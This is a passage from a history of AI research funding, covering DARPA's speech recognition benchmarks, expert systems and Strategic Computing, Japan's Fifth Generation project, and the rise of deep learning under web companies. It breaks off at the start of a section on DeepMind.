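DARPA's first task was about naval ships. BBN wrote 2,800 sentences with 991 different words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement agency, chose the test recordings and held some back for later rounds. David Pallett, who ran the tests there, sets out the scoring in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1988). The main measure, now called word error rate, is

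(substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken.

Suppose someone says "list all ships in the gulf" and the computer prints "list ships in the golf now". It has deleted "all", substituted "golf" for "gulf" and inserted "now". Three errors in six spoken words make an error rate of 50 percent, although the computer got four of the six words right. With enough insertions, the rate can exceed 100 percent.

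A recogniser that prints "is not" for "isn't" makes two errors under these rules, one substitution and one insertion, though the meaning is the same. HARPY's target in 1976 had been to understand the sentence. The new score measured transcription instead, so knowledge of what a speaker might mean was useful only if it helped to identify the words. DARPA could use the score to compare systems and track results from year to year, but it left out much of what symbolic AI researchers had been trying to achieve.

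Each system was also tested both without a grammar, when any of roughly 1,000 words might come next, and with one. By 1988 everyone had to use the same grammar, a list of permitted word pairs that left the equivalent of about 60 choices at each point. Schwartz and colleagues found that errors rose with the square root of the number of choices, so cutting the choices from 1,000 to 60 should reduce errors about fourfold. Pallett's figures show how much the grammar helped. The best systems in October 1987 had a word error rate of about 6.5 percent, while the worst results without a grammar had only about 20 percent of the words right.

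### The contests of 1987 and 1988

According to Koch and Peterson, the first two contests settled the argument between rule-based and statistical methods. They report that in 1987 BBN's hidden Markov model, a statistical system, narrowly beat a rule-based system from Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined in 1988, and the statistical system won decisively. The official test papers make the 1987 result hard to interpret.

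In March 1987 the two systems were tested under different conditions. BBN's system, BYBLOS, was speaker-dependent, meaning that it trained on the voices it would later hear, with 600 sentences from each speaker. Pallett records that it then transcribed 100 new sentences from four of these speakers. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results for its system, ANGEL, on a different 100 sentences from ten people. ANGEL was speaker-independent, so it had to recognize voices it had not trained on, which is harder. Because of these differences, BBN's narrow win is weak evidence that statistical methods worked better than rules.

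According to Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987), each team could use its own scoring software. Both teams had the full list of sentences, including the test sentences, and some of the grammars had been fitted to that list. One of the competitors, BBN, had written the list and so had helped to design the test. The systems were also very slow, getting through only three to five sentences in half an hour when visitors read to them in person.

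DARPA does not seem to have regarded the March tests as decisive. Its workshop proceedings, *Speech Recognition* (1987), describe them as a dress rehearsal and name Sears as the programme manager, although Koch and Peterson credit Wayne with organising the first competition.

The June 1988 test was fairer because every system, speaker-dependent or not, transcribed the same 300 sentences from 12 people, and the Bureau supplied the scoring software. By then Carnegie Mellon also had a statistical recogniser, SPHINX, which Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student, had built on hidden Markov models. The university had reported its results that April. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had worked on both approaches since the Bakers arrived, and some had switched to statistical methods before the supposedly decisive test, so the contest was not simply between BBN's statistics and Carnegie Mellon's rules.

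Better evidence for the statistical method comes from an experiment with BBN's own system. Carnegie Mellon's 1987 system used more than 150 hand-written pronunciation rules, such as one allowing the "i" in "Columbia" to shrink to a "y" in fluent speech. BBN tried similar rules, but Schwartz and colleagues were surprised to find that its system was most accurate with a single pronunciation for each word. Its models had already learned from recordings how neighbouring sounds affect each other, and the extra pronunciations made different words harder to tell apart. At BBN's suggestion, Carnegie Mellon then removed the alternative pronunciations from SPHINX, and the system improved dramatically. These tests changed only the hand-written knowledge, whereas BYBLOS and ANGEL also differed in other ways.

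DARPA's contests selected a method that already existed. Defence money had supported some of the early work, at the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon, and IBM had paid for much of the development while DARPA was not funding the field. IBM wanted to sell office dictation and DARPA wanted help for naval commanders, yet both arrived at hidden Markov models and word statistics. This suggests that the method succeeded on its merits, but the two funders did not reach it independently, because the Bakers had worked at both Carnegie Mellon and IBM.

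The timing of the contests also mattered. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had once dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson attribute this dismissal largely to computers being too slow, and data too scarce, to train the models. HARPY would probably have won a contest judged on a single score in 1976, and a funder who treated that result as final would have dropped the transition probabilities that later proved so useful.

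### Faster spread and narrower research

DARPA's annual evaluations soon attracted groups that the agency did not fund, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. The National Research Council found that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which then moved into products. Dragon Systems won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986 and launched a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. SPHINX's improvement after BBN's advice is a small example of how techniques spread between participants. Requiring participants to share their methods probably helped progress as much as the competition did, because Carnegie Mellon could not have learned from a score alone why it was behind.

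The Council also warned that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches. By the late 1990s some researchers were working to improve statistical recognisers by returning to grammar and meaning, which speech systems of the 1970s had tried to include. The Council concluded that funders should support competing approaches, because nobody could have predicted that techniques from outside mainstream AI would produce the best speech products. The Bakers, for example, developed Dragon inside a programme where most of their colleagues were working on something else.

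Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that if a paper needs a record score to count as important, the safest career move is to slightly adjust the current best method. They say this habit helped turn AI into a "monoculture", with almost everyone working on deep learning. But their own analysis of 90,000 papers does not show contests having this effect straight away. Several families of statistical methods remained competitive through the 1990s and 2000s, with different ones popular at different times, and the sharp concentration on deep learning began only in 2013. Benchmarks favoured methods that learned from data over hand-written ones, but for about 25 years they did not force researchers to choose a single way of learning.

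The contests also changed how researchers experienced their funders. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language processing researchers. Senior academics remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables and researchers impressed one another by demonstrating things that no machine had done before. The field was small enough for most people to know each other, so they could rely partly on reputation where they later relied on scores. One interviewee dated the change at DARPA to 2001, when Anthony Tether became its director. Older grants had paid for "crazy" ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under Tether the message every year was "show me the metrics".

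These memories, some of them decades old, do not fit the earlier record perfectly. Speech researchers had faced DARPA's numerical targets in 1971 and its regular tests since 1987. Funders of language research had never all been patient, and Tether extended a practice that Sears and Wayne had begun. Other interviewees remembered the practice spreading in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as statistical methods displaced rules in work on written text. In 1993 researchers released the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand, and groups competed for years to raise their scores on it.

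The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed disagreed sharply about whether this was good for the field. Some said that benchmarks brought researchers together and helped them give up elegant methods that performed badly. Others regretted that ideas without good early scores could not get funding, citing the decline of neural networks until 2011.

The evaluations left some room for neural networks. In *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems*, Cohen, Franco and colleagues at SRI added them to a leading hidden Markov recogniser, making it simpler and more accurate. A group facing an annual test had good reason to add neural networks to a recogniser that already worked, but much less reason to spend years building one entirely from neural networks while showing its funder worse scores.

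## Expert systems, Strategic Computing and Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1980 to 1993

The speech contests were a small part of Strategic Computing, which DARPA launched in 1983 to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. Its planners expected more from expert systems, symbolic programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. Companies were already buying expert systems, and Japan's government was funding computers to run a closely related kind of program. Companies, DARPA and the Japanese government all backed the same family of methods for a few years, but most of their enthusiasm had gone by 1993.

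### How an expert system reasons

An expert system consists of a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which finds the rules that apply and adds their conclusions to the facts. Each new conclusion may allow another rule to apply. Suppose a manufacturer checks orders for computers with these invented rules:

1. If an order includes a disk drive, it needs a disk controller.
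2. If an order needs a disk controller and the main cabinet is full, it needs a second cabinet.
3. If an order needs a second cabinet, it needs a second power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive and enough other equipment to fill the main cabinet. In forward chaining, the engine applies rule 1 to add a controller, which lets it apply rule 2 to add a second cabinet and then rule 3 to add a second power supply. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the order needs a second power supply. The answer depends on the second cabinet under rule 3, so the engine turns to rule 2 and continues until it reaches facts in the order. With either method, the program can list the rules it used.

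If the manufacturer starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller and nobody updates the rules, the program adds a controller that the customer doesn't need, then a cabinet to hold it and a power supply to run the cabinet. A clerk would probably notice the mistake. The program can't, because it contains no general knowledge of computers that it could use to check its answer.

### From DENDRAL to XCON

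Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon, built the first expert system, DENDRAL, at Stanford. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, traces it to a question about how a NASA spacecraft might recognise life on Mars. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had a procedure for listing every possible molecule with a given chemical formula. Feigenbaum's team interviewed Lederberg and another chemistry expert about how they interpreted the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up molecules and weighs the fragments. The team turned the experts' answers into rules for narrowing down the list. DENDRAL matched expert chemists on some classes of compound, according to the National Research Council, but took almost ten years to develop. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's success depends mainly on the amount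 and quality of the expert knowledge it contains.

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed between 1972 and 1980, diagnosed blood infections. Its 475 rules took twenty person-years of work. Because the rules were separate from the inference engine, the researchers could remove them and offer the engine as a "shell" for other people to fill with rules about other subjects.

XCON persuaded businesses that expert systems were useful. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered the first version to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1980. DEC sold computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON turned each customer's requirements into a complete, workable parts list. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that XCON began with 480 rules, written in a language that DARPA had helped pay for. XCON removed a long stage of review and testing,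 which cut months from delivery times. DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though Roland and Shiman credit all of the savings to XCON.

### Why companies bought expert systems

Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. This meant a company could keep the knowledge of employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs. It could also inspect the rules, which made the purchase easier to justify. XCON appeared in almost every textbook and magazine article about expert systems, and in 1983 the CBS Evening News reported that PROSPECTOR, a program based on the knowledge of nine geologists, had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State. Peter Hart, who had worked on PROSPECTOR and then started his own company, remembered that a new expert system company seemed to appear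 every week. Other companies sold expensive workstations designed to run LISP, the main language of symbolic AI.

Most buyers could not repeat DEC's success. They had bought software to automate expertise and found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, a high estimate for the time, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, which DEC could afford if its savings were close to what it reported. A company with a smaller problem could not afford such a staff. John McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete.

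Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups with university connections sold them. Databases became standard business software and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. A likely reason for the difference is that a database company could sell the same program to a bank and an airline, while an expert system needed new rules for each. XCON's rules were of little use to anyone who didn't assemble DEC computers, so expert systems gained little of the advantage that an early lead brings in Arthur's model.

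The market was also smaller than the publicity suggested. Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by an observer who worked with AI companies in the 1980s, recalls that the expert systems business "never grew to be very large". The business did survive, however. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use, and Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes companies in the 1990s selling the same basic idea under the name "business logic".

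Doug Lenat tried to fix the brittleness of expert systems by adding more rules. His Cyc project set out to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that writing it down would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc eventually reached 30 million rules without achieving this goal, partly because its developers could not make so much knowledge consistent.

### Japan chooses logic programming

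In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to develop a new kind of computer. It set up a central institute in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology, and brought in researchers from the country's main computer manufacturers. The project cost more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

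The ministry based the project on logic programming, in which the programmer states what is true and the computer searches for a proof. A program might contain two facts, that Kyoto is in Japan and that Japan is in Asia, and one rule, that if X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z. Asked whether Kyoto is in Asia, the computer looks for a place that contains Kyoto and is in Asia, and finds Japan. This is backward chaining, as in an expert system, but in logic programming the whole program runs this way. When a question could be answered in several ways, a parallel computer could try them at the same time on different processors, so the project's leaders saw logic programming as well suited to such machines.

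The institute first built workstations that ran logic programs one step at a time, and then a series of Parallel Inference Machines, the largest with hundreds of processors. It measured their speed in logical inferences per second. The machines worked, but ordinary commercial computers were improving so quickly that few people had a reason to buy specialised ones. The project did not produce programs that could converse or translate freely, which had attracted much of the publicity.

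Roland and Shiman say the Fifth Generation project contributed significantly to Japan's computing infrastructure, but they find that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, reports that most Western evaluations call the project a failure or at least an unproductive investment. The ministry had used nearly every power a funder has. It chose the method, the researchers, the hardware and the measure of speed, and it paid for ten years of work, but it could not create demand for the result.

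### Strategic Computing

After visiting Japan, Feigenbaum warned that it might overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for a national programme comparable to the space shuttle, and Haigh describes his campaign as hugely successful. Britain started its Alvey programme, and the European Community started a research initiative called ESPRIT. In the United States, DARPA began Strategic Computing and spent just over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, in addition to its spending on ordinary computing research.

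Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance chips, parallel computers and AI software together and follow the research wherever it led. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, needed something that Congress and the armed forces would pay for. The Strategic Computing plan therefore promised each service a product. The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, an assistant for fighter pilots. The Navy would get a battle management system, and the Army a self-driving vehicle. Kahn had first proposed a self-driving submarine, because it would have no terrain to deal with, but the Navy already had secret projects of that kind.

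All these products depended on expert systems. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA's plan called for 30,000 rules and a speed of 12,000 rules per second. It also called for general-purpose software that developers could adapt to any military task by adding the right knowledge. DARPA gave this job to two small Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Feigenbaum had helped found Teknowledge and sat on IntelliCorp's board. IntelliCorp had started by selling software to genetic engineers and was running short of money. Neither company managed to combine all the promised abilities in one program. Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's chief scientist, concluded in 1993 that the expert systems of the time had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

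The military products had mixed results:

- **Battle management.** At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them. By 1987 it was doing in 90 minutes work that took the staff 15 hours. Officers used it with real data from the start and told the developers what to change. A related system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* was harder to develop, because its builders at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance. The Navy removed the classified knowledge before returning the program to them, so they had to guess what it contained.
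- **The Pilot's Associate.** This was to combine five expert systems, for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation, suggesting tactics and communicating with the pilot. Lockheed and McDonnell led competing teams. Both companies paid half the cost themselves, in the hope of an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter.
- **The Autonomous Land Vehicle.** Martin Marietta built an eight-wheeled vehicle the size of a small truck, which steered mainly by video camera. In May 1985 it drove 1,016 metres along a road in 1,060 seconds, about the speed of a slow walk. By November 1987 it was averaging 14 kilometres an hour and avoiding dustbins.

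The vehicle's problems came mostly from difficulty seeing the road and had little to do with a shortage of rules. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and tyre-tracked dirt all confused its vision system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles. Martin Marietta's partners at the University of Maryland wrote one program for flat roads, another for hills and a third for hills with bends, but the third ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

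DARPA's demonstration schedule made matters worse. Cooper had expected the demonstrations to bring new ideas out of the laboratories. But Martin Marietta could not risk failing in front of the press, so its engineers chose existing techniques that would work on the day. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained that they spent much of their time "shopping" for such techniques instead of using the programme's research. The Army showed little interest. One officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and white, which made it an easy target.

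### The cuts

Strategic Computing lost funding before DARPA turned against AI. A law to reduce the federal deficit took effect in 1986, and the computing office's share of the programme fell by about a third, from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. In the autumn of 1987, Jacob Schwartz of New York University became director of the office. He had just published an essay arguing that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for particular tasks, not through any general principle of intelligence. He thought spending more on AI was like trying to row to the moon. He preferred to wait for a promising technology and then put DARPA's money behind it.

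Roland and Shiman describe Schwartz sitting at one end of a hotel dining hall while researchers stood at the other and justified their funding in fifteen minutes or less. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp learned that they would get no further contracts for their general-purpose tools. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle in April 1988. Speech recognition, with its regular tests, received more money, as did parallel computers, which Schwartz had worked on.

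Strategic Computing's total budget peaked at $132 million in 1988. DARPA was moving money from AI to faster computers rather than withdrawing from computing.

Schwartz's decisions hurt researchers who depended on DARPA but did not start the decline. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale University had already warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", in which companies failed and funding disappeared. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, the year before Schwartz arrived, and fell until around 1999. Sales of LISP workstations collapsed as companies such as Sun Microsystems produced cheaper general-purpose machines. Corporate customers were also losing interest for reasons unrelated to Schwartz.

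### Whom the patrons followed

Companies hoped to save money, the Japanese ministry hoped to lead the computer industry, and DARPA needed military products that would justify its budget. Despite these different aims, their agreement on rule-based AI is weak evidence of its merit, because they did not choose independently. Feigenbaum was connected to most of them. He developed the method, helped to start companies that sold it, publicised the Japanese project in America and had ties to both of DARPA's main contractors for expert system tools. Kahn's first draft of the Strategic Computing plan, in September 1982, cited the Japanese interest in general-purpose AI software. But Kahn had begun planning the programme in 1981, so Japan's interest probably helped him sell the idea more than it inspired it.

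The Japanese ministry made the most independent choice when it adopted logic programming, which European researchers had developed in the 1970s. Most American AI laboratories preferred LISP. But Japanese and American planners both assumed that a machine would become intelligent by drawing conclusions from statements people had written down.

There was evidence that expert systems worked, but only in narrow fields. XCON showed that a rule-based program could configure computers, and DENDRAL showed that one could identify certain molecules. Neither gave much reason to expect a general-purpose expert system. Funders who backed work beyond such narrow fields were relying on the researchers' confidence.

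*ARPA and SCI* argues that the technology wasn't ready, whoever was in charge. Its best evidence is that the fast computers in DARPA's plan eventually arrived, and expert systems gained almost nothing from them. More processing power let a program apply its rules faster, but people still had to write the rules, a weakness that Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" would predict.

Most of the $1 billion went to things other than expert systems, so it was not a full trial of them. In 1988, DARPA's computing office budgeted only $5.2 million for expert systems research. A small success could also repay a lot of spending. DART, a planning system that came out of Strategic Computing, helped organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that within months it had paid back thirty years of the agency's investment in AI. Reis had an obvious interest in saying so, but even a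 much smaller saving would have made DART a good investment.

Neural networks had meanwhile received little attention because rule-based AI dominated the field. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, one of the two most widely used in America, dismissed them in two sentences, and the planners of Strategic Computing gave them little weight. Schwartz, who had done much damage to expert systems, began to fund neural networks. Carnegie Mellon had built its own self-driving van with Strategic Computing money, and in the early 1990s it replaced the van with an army truck that used neural networks and reached 100 kilometres an hour on the highway.

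## How web companies became the main funders and deep learning took over, 1987 to 2017

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a method for training the units in the middle of a network, which Rosenblatt and Widrow had been unable to do. DARPA began funding neural networks in the late 1980s. Backpropagation made them popular for a few years, until other statistical methods overtook them. A few funders then kept the research going with modest sums, and after 2012 companies that made their money from search and advertising spent billions on it.

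### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time. Take an invented network with one input, one middle unit and one output. The middle unit's value is h = w₁x and the output is y = w₂h. If x is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, then h is 0.5 and y is 1. Suppose the right answer is 2, and measure the error as half the squared difference, which is 0.5. The slopes below give the rate at which the error changes as each quantity increases:

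- for the output y: y − 2 = −1
- for the weight w₂: −1 × h = −0.5
- for the middle unit h: −1 × w₂ = −2
- for the weight w₁: −2 × x = −2

Researchers in the 1960s lacked the calculation in the third line, which shows that the middle unit's value was too low. Training then moves each weight a small step against its slope. If the step is one tenth of the slope, w₂ becomes 2.05 and w₁ becomes 0.7, so the output rises to 1.435 and the error falls to about 0.16. In a real network, each unit also passes its total through a smooth curve. The calculation includes that curve's slope, and the all-or-nothing units of the 1960s had no useful slope.

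The method doesn't guarantee the best possible weights, and Koch and Peterson say training was slow and took repeated attempts and a good deal of fiddling. With the computers and data of the time, researchers could train only about two layers of weights.

### DARPA and Bell Labs

In 1987 DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for a study of neural networks. In 1988 it began an exploratory programme with two years of funding, which it extended to eight years because of the early results. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) reports that neural networks proved clearly superior in tests on speech, sonar signals and military targets. This assessment may be generous, because Alspector had worked on neural network chips in those years and the article includes thanks to DARPA for its support. SRI, for example, used neural networks to improve a speech recogniser based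 on hidden Markov models, not to replace it.

DARPA also invested in special chips for neural networks, including two from Intel. Ordinary processors improved so fast that the special chips lost their advantage, much as LISP workstations had.

Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, was the other important patron. In 1989 Yann LeCun built a convolutional network there to read handwritten digits. This kind of network searches for the same small patterns all over an image. The first layer of a 1998 version, LeNet-5, slid six 5-by-5 grids of weights across a 32-by-32-pixel image to produce six maps, each showing where one pattern appeared. Each grid needs 25 weights and one adjustable constant, so the layer has 156 numbers to learn. Connecting every point on the maps separately to every pixel would have required nearly 5 million.

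AT&T was also paying for the main alternative to neural networks. The mathematician Vladimir Vapnik joined Bell Labs in 1990 and helped develop the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin. Unlike a neural network, it came with mathematical guarantees, and it was at least as accurate on the small datasets of the 1990s. By the early 2000s most researchers preferred support vector machines or methods based on probability. Neural networks lost favor mostly on merit, since their strongest competitor came from the same laboratory.

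### The Canadian programme

Hinton moved to Canada in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). LeCun joined too. The programme received about $10 million over ten years.

The money gave the members regular contact. It did not have to support whole laboratories, because they already had university posts. The University of Toronto's *AM Turing Award given to Hinton* describes the three men meeting regularly and holding small unofficial gatherings before an annual conference in Vancouver, where they discussed unpublished ideas. Ilya Sutskever, then one of Hinton's students, told Toronto Life that "we were outsiders" and that about ten students worked in the laboratory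 at a time when jobs and funding were scarce.

CIFAR's programme cost about $1 million a year. DARPA's computing office budgeted five times as much for expert systems research in 1988, even though it was cutting back that year. In the 2000s DARPA funded other kinds of machine learning. A programme that began in 2002 searched large collections of records for terrorist networks, and its most influential research combined probability with logic. Another, from 2003, paid two large teams to build an assistant for office workers, and Apple's Siri grew out of it. Alspector and Dietterich give no budgets for these programmes or for the neural network ones, but they say no other U.S. agency could have funded anything as large as the office assistant.

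In 2006 Hinton's group, with help from CIFAR, showed a way to train networks with more than two layers of weights. DARPA responded to this result by returning to neural networks with a deep learning programme in 2009.

It is harder to say whether neural networks would have died out without CIFAR. Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford also worked on them, and showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up their training. The revival might have come anyway, a little later and from somewhere else. But the network that convinced most researchers came from Hinton's laboratory.

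### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The ImageNet contest gave each team 1.2 million photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories, to train a program, then tested the program on new photographs. A program could offer five guesses for each photograph and was wrong if none matched the label. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best team.

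Most of AlexNet's design was more than twenty years old. Koch and Peterson call it "nearly identical" to that of LeCun's 1989 network, which goes a bit far, since AlexNet used a simpler response curve in its units and switched units off at random during training so that it would not just memorise the photographs. Alspector and Dietterich count better algorithms, alongside data and graphics chips, as one of three causes of the breakthrough. AlexNet was also much larger. LeCun's network had three hidden layers (those between input and output) and about 10,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, 6,000 times as many. Its creators trained it in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

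This looks like a strong case for Hooker's hardware lottery, but the design also needed data that wasn't available at first. ImageNet's creators had paid people less than the minimum wage to label the pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Koch and Peterson say that a university could not have afforded the work otherwise.

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest fairly, but the rules suited it because support vector machines and the other leading methods could not make nearly as much use of graphics chips or a million examples. The contest resembled the problems of a company that already had a huge amount of data and wanted the most accurate predictions it could get from it.

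### Why web companies wanted deep learning

Google was already working on deep learning before the ImageNet result. In 2009 researchers at the University of Toronto used neural networks to make large gains in speech recognition, and the technology soon reached phones running Google's Android software, according to Kay's *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think*. Google founded its deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and then ran its cat-recognition experiment on 16,000 processors. The ImageNet result led companies across the industry to compete in deep learning. Google hired Hinton, Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a laboratory, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014.

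Web companies already had what deep learning needed. They got data from people in exchange for free services and owned some of the world's largest collections of computers. They could also make money from very small improvements, for example in online advertising.

When an advertiser pays only for clicks, the income a company can expect from showing an advertisement is the price of a click times the probability of one. In a hypothetical example, advertisement A pays $1 per click and has a 3 percent chance of being clicked, so it is worth 3 cents each time it appears. Advertisement B pays $2 but has a 1 percent chance, so it is worth 2 cents. If a program wrongly estimates B's chance at 2 percent, it values B at 4 cents and shows it instead of A. That error of one percentage point costs the company an average of 1 cent per appearance, or $10 million over a billion appearances.

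A factory that used the same program to sort parts would gain much less from fixing such an error. A web company also avoided DEC's problem of collecting new rules whenever its products changed, because it could retrain a network on fresh data. One network could serve every user.

Deep learning also suited the way large companies plan. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Companies were happy to publish their methods because, as Bengio has pointed out, their advantage lay in private data. Publishing also kept university researchers working on questions that the companies cared about. Each outsider who adopted deep learning made it more useful to the next, as in Arthur's model.

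By 2017 the companies were inventing new designs themselves. That year Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that relates every word in a passage to every other word. Doubling a passage's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so the design appealed most to people with plenty of computers.

### Companies replace governments

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far AI research had moved into companies. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives their main results:

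| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences, including joint work | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best results on 20 benchmarks, including joint work | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

In 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

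Private budgets had grown far larger than public ones, though public budgets had not shrunk. U.S. agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Koch and Peterson put the whole U.S. government's spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, against at least $20 billion for Google, Microsoft and Meta, Facebook's parent company. Kenneth Church had credited DARPA's tests, run by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), with rescuing speech research, but he told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters".

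Companies still make most of the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities working alone made one. The list is hand-picked, so the companies' 91.6 percent share is not directly comparable with the 96 percent in the table.

Companies have become less prominent in published research. They produced 11.5 percent of AI papers in 2024, and the number of company papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cited earlier research showing that papers with company authors received about twice as many citations as others. Growing secrecy is a likelier explanation for companies' lower prominence than declining influence. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models.

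Universities have also recovered some of their share of new AI PhDs. *AI in Academia* reports that industry hired 62.75 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, down from a peak of 77 percent in 2022. Stanford HAI describes industry's share as flat, but its other figures suggest that the number of PhDs industry hired was flat. The total number of new AI PhDs grew by 22 percent and all of the growth went to universities, which would cut a 77 percent industry share to about 63 percent.

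*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited scholars are the most likely to leave universities for companies, and that their later papers tend to be less novel and have less impact. Companies may be steering them toward safer topics. But researchers who move at the height of their success would often look less impressive afterwards wherever they went, and companies may be keeping some of their best work secret.

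### Is AI research a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson based their monoculture claim on 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched for keywords linked to five approaches and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each. When the rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013, the rate for the other approaches hardly changed.

Koch and Peterson write that these other approaches "effectively faded away", since a steady number of papers makes up a falling share of a fast-growing field. If 100 papers a year use a method, its share is 10 percent when the field publishes 1,000 papers and 2.5 percent when it publishes 4,000, even if nobody has abandoned the method. So the data fit many newcomers choosing deep learning better than they fit other researchers being driven out. The count also treats neural networks as one approach, although a network that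 labels photographs and one that plays Go have different uses and often different designs. However, several people at Apple, Google and Microsoft told Koch and Peterson that the influence of big companies had narrowed the field, which a count of keywords could easily miss.

The sudden rise in 2013 came right after AlexNet's victory, when Facebook was only starting its laboratory and Google had yet to buy DeepMind. The benchmark result therefore explains the start of the concentration better than company money does. Companies probably did more to make it last, because they hired the graduates and had the computers to build larger networks. They also gained influence over the benchmarks. A study described by AIhub found that datasets created by about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning, and Koch and Peterson report that companies and elite universities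 produce most of the benchmarks.

A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, keeps the term "monoculture" but puts more weight on a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which is deep learning's strength. It is hard to explain how a large network reaches its answers, so reviewers struggle to judge one by anything except its score and rely even more on benchmarks. The new abstract does not mention the U.S. government, which the 2024 abstract credited with redirecting the field.

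This cycle could continue without any funder intending it, but someone would still have to pay for the computers. Brookings reports that Canadian academics' demand for graphics processors on the national research computing service had grown 25-fold since 2013. The service could meet only a fifth of that demand.

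## Google, DeepMind and game-playing reinforcement learning, 2010 to 2026

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London laboratory was best known for a program that played old video games. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years while the laboratory moved on to harder games. In 2026 DeepMind's top priority is Gemini, Google's language model, although DeepMind's founders had doubted that language was a good route to intelligence.

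### Why DeepMind chose games

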